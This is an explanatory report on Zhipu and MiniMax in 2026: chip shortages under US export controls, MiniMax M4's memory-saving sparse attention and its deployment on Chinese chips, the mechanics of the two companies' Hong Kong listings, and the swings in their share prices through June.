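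A developer that lacks chips for serving its models has to turn customers away, slow the service down or charge more, and it loses revenue immediately. A shortage of chips for training delays the next model or makes it smaller, which customers notice only when a competitor releases something better. Serving and training also compete for chips, so a popular subscription can quickly leave fewer for research.

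### Rationing and rule changes in 2026

In late January 2026, soon after it listed, Zhipu cut the number of new Coding Plan subscriptions it sold each day to a fifth of the earlier level because heavy use was straining its capacity. When it released GLM-5 in February, it gave subscribers access in stages for the same reason. It also raised prices. The rationing is fairly strong evidence of a real shortage, since a company that wants to show investors rapid growth has little reason to refuse paying customers.

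The United States loosened one of its general rules that January. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but it agreed to consider them case by case, subject to conditions on quantity, testing and use. The change did not cover Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which includes the GB300. Chinese officials meanwhile discouraged purchases of American chips to protect domestic chipmakers, so a US licence did not guarantee a sale.

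The change offered more to MiniMax than to Zhipu. Zhipu was on the Entity List, whose restrictions come on top of the general rules, so its suppliers still faced a presumption of refusal. Zhipu could benefit only indirectly, if a cloud company bought more chips and rented some out.

Zhipu meanwhile moved some of its work to Chinese chips. In January it released GLM-Image, an image generator trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Later in the year, before launching GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu tested the model on the public under another name and ran all the traffic on Chinese chips, according to Economic Information Daily's *国产大模型与自主算力基座加速适配* (2026). Neither case shows that Zhipu could do without American chips for its largest models, because training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a flagship language model, and the public test involved only serving the model at scale.

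### How M4 saves memory

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, about 12 times as many as M2, and accepts up to a million tokens of text at a time. MiniMax says that HBM is relatively scarce in China and that its limited supply is a main constraint on the company's research, so it designed M4 to need less of it.

Most of the saving comes from a step called attention, in which the model relates each new token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in what is called the KV cache. With ordinary "full" attention, the model reads the entire cache for each new token. M2 still used full attention, as Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

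With sparse attention, a model reads only the parts of the cache that seem relevant. In the first version of MiniMax's method, described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a quick index search scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens, and the model reads the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of full attention but only doubles the work on the selected blocks. At a million tokens, attention over the selected blocks takes about 0.4% as many operations as full attention would. The index search adds more operations, and their number still quadruples when the text doubles, though from a much lower level.

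*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said only about 0.2% of the data enters M4's calculations. This matches selecting about 2,000 tokens from a million, so M4 may well use a similar setting.

Reading less of the cache does not make the cache itself smaller. As *XM-Sparse* (2026) explains, the server must keep the whole history, because the model may later need a token that it skips now. MiniMax dealt with this in two ways:

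- In MSA2, the new version of its sparse attention, 128 parts of the attention step share one set of stored numbers. This cuts the cache for each token to a quarter of its previous size.
- A storage system called MFlashKV moves most of the cache to solid-state drives, the kind of storage found in laptops, which are much cheaper than HBM but also much slower. HBM keeps the index and the blocks in frequent use. The system predicts which blocks the model will need and fetches them while the chip is still working on the previous layer.

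MiniMax reports that MSA2 processes input 4.48 times as fast as the earlier version and generates output eight times as fast. These numbers come from tests of the attention step alone, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), so the speedup for the whole model will be smaller.

### M4 on Chinese chips

MiniMax adapted M4 to run on the Huawei 950DT and on the Zhenwu M890, a chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. On the 950DT, MiniMax measured 1,589 tokens a second per chip while each user received 100 tokens a second, so each chip served about 16 users at once.

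At M4's Chinese price of RMB20 per million output tokens, a chip running constantly at that rate would earn about RMB114 an hour, not counting charges for input tokens. Chi and Xu report that DeepSeek's figures for its own model are similar, at about RMB118 an hour from one Ascend card at off-peak prices. These amounts suggest that Chinese chips can support a paid service, although no service keeps every chip fully busy all day.

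MiniMax also claims that M4 on the 950DT handles three times as many tokens as Kimi K3.1, from its Chinese competitor Moonshot, on the GB300. The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it cannot show that the Huawei chip is as good as Nvidia's. M4 would probably run faster on a GB300 too. The result also depends on the speed each user gets. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that above about 130 tokens a second per user, M4 on the Huawei chip falls behind DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on the GB300.

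每日经济新闻 states that this work on Chinese chips was for inference and that MiniMax did not train M4 on them. The headline of 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* also refers to deployment for inference. One short report, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026), instead says that MiniMax made full use of Chinese chips to train a model of this size.

The disagreement may come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights based on the results. Producing the attempts is the same work as serving users, so chips that are good at serving can do it while other chips adjust the weights. MiniMax says that M4's speed on the 950DT lets it carry out reinforcement learning cheaply and on a large scale. The company used a fifth as much computing on this stage as on pre-training, the long first stage. Chinese chips may therefore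 have contributed to M4's training without doing the part that needs the most arithmetic.

### Whether the controls hold the companies back

The evidence that they do comes largely from the companies themselves. At a MiniMax event on 6 December, Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on building it. A founder may prefer this explanation to others, such as weaker research. But it was awkward to volunteer days after M4 had sent the shares up sharply, and it fits poorly with what MiniMax had told investors about its reliance on American technology.

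M4's test results also show a gap. The model came first among open-weight models in 27 of the 30 tests that MiniMax reported, but it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the coding tests FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (33.0 against 48.8) and SWE-Marathon (44.0 against 73.3). Computing power cannot explain the whole gap, since Anthropic also has far more money and more researchers.

The opposite view is that shortages have pushed Chinese developers to find better methods. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026) quotes people in the industry who say that models like M4 reduce the need for imported chips and give Chinese chipmakers more time to improve. Yan said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines changes to the model, the software and the use of hardware, but the memory savings are fairly well documented.

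MiniMax had other reasons to save computing, though. It was already telling investors before the listing that it had adopted efficient designs "at an early stage", and a small company in a price war would want them even without export controls. MiniMax also published its first sparse attention method in June 2026, so an American developer with many more chips can use it too. Such methods make a given model cheaper to run, but they do much less to close the gap with a competitor that has the same methods and more hardware.

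Other Chinese companies have trained models on Chinese chips. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei chips, and Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Chi and Xu in the state-run Global Times. China Telecom's model is about a tenth the size of M4. Experts quoted by Economic Information Daily, also state-run, warn that Chinese chips are still weaker and in limited supply, and that moving to them could slow the development of new models and raise training costs for some time.

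The workaround is convincing for serving models, but much less so for training the largest ones. The controls on chipmaking machines and HBM will probably matter most from now on, because they limit how many chips like the 950DT China can make, however well MiniMax uses each one.

Zhipu's place on the Entity List seems to have mattered less than the general export controls. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and had to ration subscriptions, but MiniMax, which is not on it, complained of the same shortage. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Zhipu may have paid more for its computing or accepted worse terms. But as long as both can rent from the same Chinese cloud providers, they depend on the same limited stock of chips.

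## The offerings and the first days of trading in January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax planned to spend most of the proceeds of their offerings on research, largely on computing power, which was in short supply. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion at HK$116.20 a share, and MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion at HK$165 a share. Both then issued extra shares, which brought the combined total to HK$10.5 billion (US$1.35 billion). Zhipu's shares closed their first day 13% above the offer price, while MiniMax's more than doubled.

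### The terms

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Public offer | 30 December to 5 January | 31 December to 6 January |
| First day of trading | 8 January | 9 January |
| Offer price | HK$116.20, fixed in advance | HK$165, from a range of HK$151 to HK$165 |
| Shares first offered | 37,419,500 | 25,389,220 |
| Smallest application | 100 shares (HK$11,737) | 20 shares (HK$3,333) |
| Sponsors | CICC | CICC and UBS |
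| American buyers | excluded | large institutions only |

At these prices the two companies were worth almost the same. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu's underwriters, put Zhipu at about HK$51 billion. Caixin Global (2026) put MiniMax at HK$50.4 billion, and a later increase in the size of the offering added HK$0.6 billion. MiniMax had less revenue, so its investors paid about 214 times 2024 revenue, compared with 150 times for Zhipu.

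China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a Beijing investment bank, sponsored both listings. Zhipu's other main banks were also Chinese. MiniMax also had the Swiss bank UBS as a sponsor, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as coordinators, according to TMTPost's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Seeks Up to HK$4.19 Billion* (2025).

MiniMax could sell shares to large US institutions under Rule 144A, an exemption from the usual US registration requirements. But Zhipu, which listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, excluded all "U.S. persons" as defined in the US rule on investment in Chinese AI. That rule is separate from the Entity List, which does not limit who may own Zhipu's shares.

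### Why the published totals differ

News reports give several figures for what each company raised, because they count at different stages.

| Stage | Shares (million) | HK$ billion | US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, at listing | 37.42 | 4.35 | 557 |
| Zhipu, with over-allotment | 43.03 | 5.00 | 641 |
| MiniMax, as first offered | 25.39 | 4.19 | 537 |
| MiniMax, with offer-size option | 29.20 | 4.82 | 618 |
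| MiniMax, with over-allotment as well | 33.58 | 5.54 | 710 |

The usual combined figure of US$1.2 billion adds Zhipu's total at listing to MiniMax's after the offer-size option.

An offer-size option lets a company sell more shares before trading starts if orders are strong. MiniMax's covered 15% of the original offering, or 3,808,380 shares, and its banks could use it until two business days before the listing. The over-allotment option covered a further 15% of the enlarged offering, so MiniMax sold 32% more shares in total than it had first advertised. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) links the HK$4.8 billion figure to the over-allotment option, but it includes only the offer-size shares. TechNode gives the final total of HK$5.54 billion.

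The over-allotment option helps underwriters steady the share price. They first sell up to 15% more shares than the company has issued, and some buyers agree to wait for delivery. If the price falls, the stabilising bank can buy shares in the market, at or below the offer price, and deliver those. If the price rises, the underwriters use the option to buy new shares from the company at the offer price and deliver those.

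CICC bought 722,600 Zhipu shares on the first day at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20, spending about HK$84 million. It resold them by 2 February at HK$190.70 to HK$262 instead of delivering them to the waiting buyers, and gained between HK$54 million and HK$105 million. On 4 February, the last day allowed, the underwriters had Zhipu issue all 5,612,900 extra shares at HK$116.20. Zhipu also benefited, because it would have issued 722,600 fewer shares if CICC had delivered the ones it bought.

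MiniMax's underwriters exercised their over-allotment option in full on 9 January, the first day of trading, according to Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP (00100) Concludes Price Stabilization Period and Actions*.

### Net proceeds and what they were for

Zhipu expected to raise HK$4.17 billion after expenses, and the over-allotment shares added HK$633 million, for a total of HK$4.81 billion. The underwriters' commission was 2% of the money raised, plus up to 1% at Zhipu's discretion.

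MiniMax forecast net proceeds of HK$3.82 billion, assuming a price of HK$158, the middle of its range, and no sale of extra shares. At HK$165, with both options used and commission at a similar rate, it would have received roughly HK$5.3 billion.

| Planned use | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Developing models | 70% | 70% |
| Products and platforms | 10% | 20% |
| Partners and strategic investments | 10% | – |
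| Working capital and general purposes | 10% | 10% |
| Period | 2026 to 2028 | 2026 to 2030 |

Zhipu meant to spend its money much faster than MiniMax, although their plans look alike. It scheduled HK$1.44 billion, about half of its model budget, for 2026 alone, or roughly 40% of what it spent on research in 2025. The model budget included a fifth of all proceeds for pre-training, a fifth for reasoning models and a tenth for agents.

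MiniMax planned to spend 50% of the proceeds on computing for its models and 20% on staff to develop them, spread evenly over five years. Based on the proceeds it forecast, computing would receive about US$49 million a year. The final proceeds were larger, but half of them would still be only about US$68 million a year, less than MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud alone in 2025. The offering could therefore cover only a small part of MiniMax's computing needs, and the company was raising money again by July.

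### What "1,159 times oversubscribed" measures

The multiple compares orders from the Hong Kong public with the shares first set aside for them, which were only 5% of each offering.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Public tranche at the start (shares) | 1,871,000 | 1,269,480 |
| Value at the offer price | HK$217 million | HK$209 million |
| Orders as a multiple of the tranche | 1,159 | 1,837 |
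| Value of orders | HK$252 billion | HK$385 billion |
| Chance of success for the smallest application | 5% | 2.81% |
| Application needed to be sure of one lot | HK$2.35 million | HK$0.67 million |

Zhipu's orders of HK$252 billion were 58 times the value of the whole offering. That is still high demand, but the multiple is far below 1,159.

Applicants ordered HK$252 billion of Zhipu shares, more than they wanted to own, because they knew they would receive only a small part of what they ordered. According to the etnet odds in the table, someone who applied for a single lot of 100 Zhipu shares had a one-in-twenty chance of getting it, and had to apply for 200 lots to be certain of one. The rules allowed a single applicant to order up to half of the initial public tranche, which cost about HK$110 million with fees. About 2,300 orders of that size would have been enough to produce Zhipu's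 entire oversubscription multiple.

Few applicants could pay such sums themselves, so brokers lent them most of the money for a few days. Jiemian's *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering* reports that these loans, known as margin financing, passed HK$253.3 billion for MiniMax. Dividing that amount by the HK$209 million tranche gives roughly the headline's 1,209. That multiple seems to count only orders placed with borrowed money, while the final 1,837 counts all orders. On that reading, about two-thirds of the public demand for MiniMax came from orders placed with borrowed money.

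The expected profit on a small application was about HK$100 for MiniMax and about HK$77 for Zhipu. A successful applicant for one MiniMax lot of 20 shares made HK$3,600 by the end of the first day, but the chance of success was only 2.81%. Applying was cheap, so even a small expected profit could attract a very large number of orders.

*Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026) reports that professional investors ordered 15.3 times the shares in Zhipu's international tranche. Those orders were worth about HK$63 billion, a quarter of the value of the public orders, although the international tranche was 19 times as large. The 15.3 figure is probably a better guide to lasting demand than the public tranche's 1,159, although funds also ask for more shares than they want when they expect the banks to cut their allotments.

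### How the public tranche grew to 20%

Under Chapter 18C, the public share of an offering rises from 5% to 10% if public orders reach 10 times the initial public tranche, and to 20% if they reach 50 times, provided that the international tranche is fully subscribed. Public orders for Zhipu's shares reached 23 times the upper threshold. Its public tranche therefore grew from 1,871,000 shares to 7,483,900, worth HK$870 million, and its international tranche shrank from 35.5 million shares to 29.9 million.

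The public ordered 290 times as many shares as this larger tranche contained. MiniMax also passed the threshold, which raised its public tranche to 20% of the original offering, or about 5.1 million shares. Public orders were around 460 times that number.

The rules cap the public's share of the offering at 20%, however many people apply, and require at least half of the shares to go to independent professional investors who help set the price. This limits how much a rush of public orders placed with borrowed money can change who owns the company on the first day, but it also keeps the initial public tranche small and the advertised oversubscription multiples very high.

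### The first two days

Zhipu opened at HK$120 on Thursday 8 January, 3% above the offer price. In celebrating the listing, Cyberport valued the company at HK$52.8 billion, which matches the opening price. The shares then fell briefly below the offer price, with CICC buying at HK$116.10, but recovered later in the day.

Reports differ slightly on Zhipu's first-day close. *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026) gives HK$131.50, a rise of 13.2%, while Lv gives HK$130.60, a rise of 12.4%. The higher figure is more likely right, because Bloomberg also reported a 13% gain. Lv may have used a price from just before the closing auction.

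MiniMax opened at HK$235.40 on Friday, 43% above its offer price. It was up as much as 91% by mid-afternoon, according to China Daily's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026), and closed at HK$345, up 109%. That price valued the company at about HK$107 billion. Zhipu rose another 20.6% the same day, to about HK$158.60 a share and a market value of HK$70 billion.

### Other AI and chip listings that fortnight

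Zhipu and MiniMax were two of several AI companies that listed around the New Year. China Daily reported that about half of the 11 companies planning to list in Hong Kong in January were AI companies. Zhipu shared its listing ceremony with the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX and the surgical robotics company Edge Medical.

| Company | Business | First day | Public orders (multiple) | First-day change |
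|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico Medicine | drug discovery with AI | 30 December | 1,427 | – |
| Biren | AI chips | 2 January | over 2,300 | +76% |
| Zhipu | large models | 8 January | 1,159 | +13% |
| MiniMax | large models | 9 January | 1,837 | +109% |

The Insilico figure comes from Zhitong Finance (2025), a Chinese financial news service. Multiples above 1,000 were evidently common in those two weeks, and Zhipu's was the lowest of the four.

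Hong Kong listings that raised at least US$700 million between 2020 and 2025 gained a weighted average of nearly 23% on their first day, according to *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026). Zhipu and MiniMax both raised somewhat less than that at listing, so the comparison is rough, but it makes Zhipu's debut look slightly weak and MiniMax's exceptional. First-day gains could be much larger in Shanghai, where the chip designer MetaX rose 693% on its debut in December.

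### Why MiniMax rose so much more

The most obvious explanation for MiniMax's rise is its business, but that explains why investors preferred MiniMax better than it explains why the offer price was so far below what they would pay a day or two later. MiniMax had consumer apps and earned over 70% of its revenue abroad, so it depended less on Chinese institutions and their budgets. Investors knew this before the offering, and the offer price already put a higher multiple on MiniMax's revenue than on Zhipu's.

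The Entity List probably mattered less than the exclusion of American buyers. Biren was also on a US trade restriction list, and its shares rose 76%. The exclusion kept a group of large funds out of Zhipu's order book, while MiniMax could sell to them. Any US institutions that received fewer MiniMax shares than they wanted could have tried to buy the rest in the market on Friday.

The pricing method also affected first-day trading. MiniMax had published a maximum price of HK$165 before it took orders. When demand exceeded expectations, it sold more shares but did not raise the maximum, so many investors started Friday with fewer shares than they wanted. Zhipu's price was also fixed, and at least one analyst thought it was far too low. Douglas Kim, whom Wang cites from Bloomberg, valued Zhipu at HK$223 a share, based on 100 times sales. If investors had agreed with him, the fixed price should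 have led to a large gain on Thursday, Zhipu's first day of trading, but they did not.

Tranche sizes can explain very little of the difference between the two listings. Both public tranches started at 5% of the offering and rose to 20% under the same rule, and each company sold between 8% and 10% of its shares at listing. Cornerstone investors took a large part of both offerings.

Timing probably explains some of the difference. Zhipu listed alongside two other companies on a day when the Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, fell 1.17%. Zhipu's 20.6% rise on Friday suggests that MiniMax's debut, or a better day, changed how investors saw both companies. But Zhipu's shares were still only 36% above their offer price after two days, so timing cannot account for most of the gap.

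Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian, whose Hong Kong arm was one of Zhipu's underwriters, told Bloomberg that short-term speculators and long-term institutions were buying MiniMax, and that some money may have moved out of American shares because of worries about an AI bubble. Marvin Chen of Bloomberg Intelligence thought it was too early in the Chinese AI boom for investors to tell winners from losers. Stronger demand for MiniMax combined with a capped price is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the two debuts. But Chen's caution seems right, because two first days of trading are very little evidence about which business was better.

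### What a doubling costs the company

A company receives none of the gain when its shares rise on the first day of trading. MiniMax received HK$165 per share, less fees, and investors who got shares in the offering gained a further HK$180 per share. Bankers call this gain "money left on the table".

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165.00 |
| First-day close | HK$131.50 | HK$345.00 |
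| Difference per share | HK$15.30 | HK$180.00 |
| Shares sold at listing | 37.42 million | 29.20 million |
| Money left on the table | HK$0.57 billion | HK$5.26 billion |

At the close of the first day of trading, the shares MiniMax sold at listing were worth HK$5.26 billion (US$674 million) more than investors had paid for them. This difference was larger than the amount MiniMax raised at listing and equal to about 2.7 years of its adjusted losses at the 2025 rate. The over-allotment shares, which MiniMax also sold at HK$165, add another HK$0.79 billion to the difference.

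Existing shareholders bore this cost through dilution. At HK$345 a share, MiniMax could have raised the same HK$4.82 billion by selling 14 million shares instead of 29.2 million, and its earlier owners would have kept about another 5% of the company. The shares they still held had also doubled in value on paper, which gave them some compensation.

The calculation overstates what MiniMax could have raised. Friday's buyers set the closing price by trading a small number of shares, and the banks probably could not have sold 29 million at HK$345. An offering also needs some discount, because investors who commit money before trading starts risk the price falling, as Zhipu's briefly did. MiniMax traded below its HK$165 offer price before the end of the year, so that price looks much less like a mistake over eleven months than it did after one day.

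## The rise in both shares from January to June 2026

MiniMax's shares rose from an offer price of HK$165 to as high as HK$1,330 by March, then lost about two-thirds of their value by mid-June. Zhipu's shares rose later and further, from HK$116.20 in the offering to a close of HK$2,410 on 22 June, which valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion (US$128 billion). New models and the spread of software agents set off many of the large rises. Zhipu's revenue also grew quickly, but its share price grew several times faster.

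### Closing prices and highs

| 2026 | Zhipu close (HK$) | Zhipu value (US$ billion) | MiniMax close (HK$) | MiniMax value (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 226 | 12.8 | 532 (4 February) | 21.4 |
| February | 575 | 32.9 | 763.50 | 30.7 |
| March | 694 | 39.6 | 1,238 (18 March) | 49.8 |
| April | 868 | 49.6 | 713 | 28.7 |
| May | 1,595 | 91.2 | 840 | 33.8 |
| June | 2,174 (24 June) | 124.3 | 424 (15 June) | 17.0 |

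(These are month-end closes except where the table gives a date. Zhipu's closes up to April are worked back from the May close, using monthly returns from PortfoliosLab. MiniMax's April close comes from Simply Wall St's *MiniMax Group Inc. SEHK:100 주식 보고서*, which shows a one-month gain of 17.81% to HK$840. Its close on 4 February comes from Google Finance.)

Zhipu's market value first closed above US$40 billion (HK$312 billion) on 20 February, when its shares closed at about HK$726. It fell below that level the next trading day and closed above it again on 18 March, with the shares at HK$742.50. MiniMax first passed US$40 billion on 9 March, when it closed at HK$997, according to Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)* (2026). With 313.6 million shares, it was worth US$40.1 billion. Some data services count only 309.3 million shares, apparently leaving out those from the over-allotment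 option. On that count, the date would be 10 March.

The highest prices during the day were well above the closing prices, especially at Zhipu:

| | Highest price that day (HK$) | Close (HK$) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 18 March | 1,330 | 1,238 | −7% |
| Zhipu, 29 May | 1,993 | 1,595 | −20% |
| Zhipu, 22 June | 2,980 | 2,410 | −19% |

Sources differ slightly on MiniMax's high. etnet (2026) quoted the shares at HK$1,326 on the afternoon of 18 March, Stock Analysis gives HK$1,330 as the highest price up to mid-April, and TMTPost's *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing* gives HK$1,333.

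### GLM-5 and M2.5 in February

Caixin (2026) reported that Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February and had adapted it to run on chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon. Zhipu designed the 744-billion-parameter model mainly for programming and agents. Its shares closed 29% higher that day at HK$402, according to Lv (2026) in *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*.

Zhipu's shares reached HK$492 the next day, a gain of about 120% in a week. Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026) gives several reasons: GLM-5 had just become the top open model in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and Zhipu had raised the price of its Coding Plan by 30% and hired advisers for a Shanghai listing. But the shares were already above HK$400, the price that the bank JPMorgan, one of their strongest supporters, had forecast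 for the end of the year. Bloomberg also warned that thin trading might be exaggerating the moves.

MiniMax rose about 40% in the same week. Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026) reported that the stock gained another 25% on 16 February, a shortened trading day in Hong Kong, after the company released its M2.5 model.

The next few sessions support Bloomberg's warning, because the outlook for a company's sales rarely changes as much in three trading days as Zhipu's share price did. The shares gained 42.7% on 20 February, the first trading day after the Lunar New Year holiday, and lost 22.8% on the 23rd. By late morning on the 24th they were up again, by 20%, according to etnet.

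### OpenClaw and MiniMax's peak

In March, MiniMax benefited more than Zhipu from the popularity of OpenClaw, a free AI agent program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Users connect OpenClaw to a separate language model, usually through an API, and it then does tasks such as searching the web, running code or handling files. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster".

MiniMax was early to launch a cloud-based assistant built on OpenClaw, releasing MaxClaw on 26 February. It was also one of the model suppliers that OpenClaw supported directly. Its M2.1 model tied with Google's Gemini 3 for the highest success rate on PinchBench, a ranking of models for this kind of work, according to GMT Eight's *The “Lobster” Era Brings A Boon For Large Model Companies* (2026).

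MiniMax's first results after the listing also helped its shares, which rose 9.1% to HK$821 on 3 March, the day after it reported its 2025 results. Its founder, Yan Junjie, expected token use to grow by between 10 and 100 times in 2026, according to Jiemian News' *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

MiniMax's shares then gained 23.8% on 9 March and 22.4% on 10 March, when they closed at HK$1,220. Jiang's *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* attributes the rise partly to OpenClaw. After a small fall on 11 March, MiniMax was worth HK$352.2 billion, more than Baidu's HK$338.3 billion. Zhang and Liu's *MiniMax's Market Value Tops Baidu's After Chinese AI Startup's Stock Surge* notes that Baidu had more than 239 times MiniMax's revenue.

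MiniMax's shares peaked a week later, on 18 March. Both companies' shares rose by about a fifth that day, so investors were probably reacting to something that affected the whole business of selling tokens.

### Why agents let prices rise

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors in March that the company had raised its API prices by a cumulative 83% in the first quarter while usage rose 400%, TMTPost reported. The increases followed two years of price cuts.

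Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. Huxiu's *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026) estimates that a chat uses tens or hundreds of tokens, while a complex agent task can use millions or tens of millions. Much of the difference arises because a model does not retain earlier requests, so the agent has to send it the whole record of the task at each step. If a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the requests grow from 2,000 tokens to 100,000, and together they contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. A task with twice as many steps would use about four times as many tokens.

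Most of those are cached tokens, which are cheaper. This is probably why Zhipu used the cached-token price in coding when it compared itself with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A small difference in quality also matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot, because one mistake can spoil a long task. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a 50-step task without an error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. The better model's developer could therefore charge about 66% more per token, and each finished task would still cost the same. Real agents can detect and correct some of their errors, so this example exaggerates the effect. But it explains why a programmer might pay more for GLM-5 when a cheaper model was available.

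The third reason is the shortage of computing power. In 2024, the large internet companies had spare capacity and cut prices to fill it. In early 2026, Zhipu was rationing its coding subscription. A company with no spare capacity gains nothing from a lower price, because it cannot serve the extra customers. If it raises the price, it mainly loses customers it would have turned away anyway.

Free weights still pushed prices towards the cost of computing, but a shortage of chips raised that cost. The models' size also limited how many users could run the free version themselves instead of paying for the API. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* says the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips or similar ones, and calls it "an API model for 99% of users".

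Zhipu's revenue probably grew less than its usage and price figures together imply. A 400% rise in usage and an 83% rise in price would make revenue more than nine times as high. But Zhipu raised prices in stages, so it sold many of the tokens at lower prices, and some customers paid a fixed subscription. Huxiu puts Zhipu's annualised revenue at over US$250 million at the end of March. Even if all of that came from cloud services, it was only about five times the annualised revenue of those services in the second half of 2025.

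Part of the price rise also covered higher costs, since GLM-5 was a larger model than those before it. Zhipu's cloud business had a gross margin of 18.9% for all of 2025. Huxiu uses this figure to suggest that the business became more profitable as prices rose, but it predates the 2026 price rises.

DeepSeek kept cutting its prices while others raised theirs. MiniMax charged more for API access to its next flagship, M3, but still advertised its subscription as good value.

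### DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's lead in April and May

Zhipu raised its API prices again when it released GLM-5.1, charging 8% to 17% more than for older models, and its shares rose 16.2% to HK$904.50, according to AllMind's *Zhipu shares jump on second AI price hike this year*. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares were up more than 570% from their offer price and MiniMax's were up more than 470%.

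DeepSeek then previewed its V4 model in two versions, a powerful one called Pro and a cheaper one called Flash. Both can handle up to a million tokens of text. Zhipu fell 8% to HK$946 and MiniMax fell 4.7% to HK$818.50, according to AllMind's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares slide after DeepSeek unveils new open-source model*. Investors had reason to worry, since DeepSeek had started one price war and badly hurt Chinese competitors with R1.

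Zhipu's shares continued to fall until 28 April, when they closed at HK$800, 22% below their peak a few days earlier, according to Stock Analysis. They made up the loss during May. One reason may be that DeepSeek was short of computing power too. Soon after releasing V4, it removed file uploads and then web search from the model's Expert Mode, citing "tight resources". If DeepSeek could not serve all its customers at a low price, it was less of a threat to Zhipu, which charged more.

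MiniMax did not recover in the same way. Its shares had fallen to HK$663 by about 20 May, according to Simply Wall St's *MiniMax Group Inc. SEHK:100 株式レポート*, and were still far below their March high at the end of the month. By then Zhipu was worth 2.7 times as much as MiniMax.

TMTPost attributes the change to investors' preferences. In January, they liked consumer apps and foreign sales. By May, they were more interested in AI for offices and programmers, and some saw Zhipu as a Chinese Anthropic. This probably explains part of the gap, but MiniMax was also growing quickly. Its annualised revenue had doubled in two months to more than US$300 million in May, compared with Zhipu's US$250 million at the end of March. Zhipu may have overtaken MiniMax by May, but its revenue is unlikely to have been close to 2.7 times as large.

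Zhipu's shares rose 84% in May. On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised US$65 billion at a valuation of US$965 billion, which Huxiu says briefly encouraged Zhipu's investors. The next day, the shares rose 23% to HK$1,993, and for a short time Zhipu was worth more than the phone and car maker Xiaomi. The price then fell to HK$1,500 in about half an hour and closed at HK$1,595, down 1.4% for the day.

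### Entry into the Hang Seng Tech Index

The company that runs Hong Kong's main share indexes announced on 22 May that Zhipu and MiniMax would join the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies. They joined on 8 June.

An index fund promises its investors the same return as an index, so it holds every share in the index in the same proportion. If Zhipu makes up 0.53% of the index, a fund with US$1 billion must own about US$5.3 million of Zhipu shares. A manager who thinks the price is far too high must still buy, because without the shares the fund's return will differ from the index's when their price changes. Index funds usually buy close to when a change to the index takes effect, whatever the price is then.

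Other investors can take advantage of this by buying after the announcement and selling to the funds later. A share may therefore rise before it joins an index and fall afterwards.

The amounts that funds had to buy were fairly small. Morgan Stanley estimated in April that the two companies might eventually make up 5% to 7% of the index, which would bring in US$1.25 billion to US$1.75 billion (Wu, 2026, *Hong Kong tech gauge welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone amid slump*). Those figures imply that funds tracking the index held about US$25 billion. But Zhipu started at only 0.53% of the index and MiniMax at 0.36%, so the funds needed about US$133 million of Zhipu shares and US$90 million of MiniMax shares. For comparison, investors traded US$123 million of Zhipu shares on one day in March.

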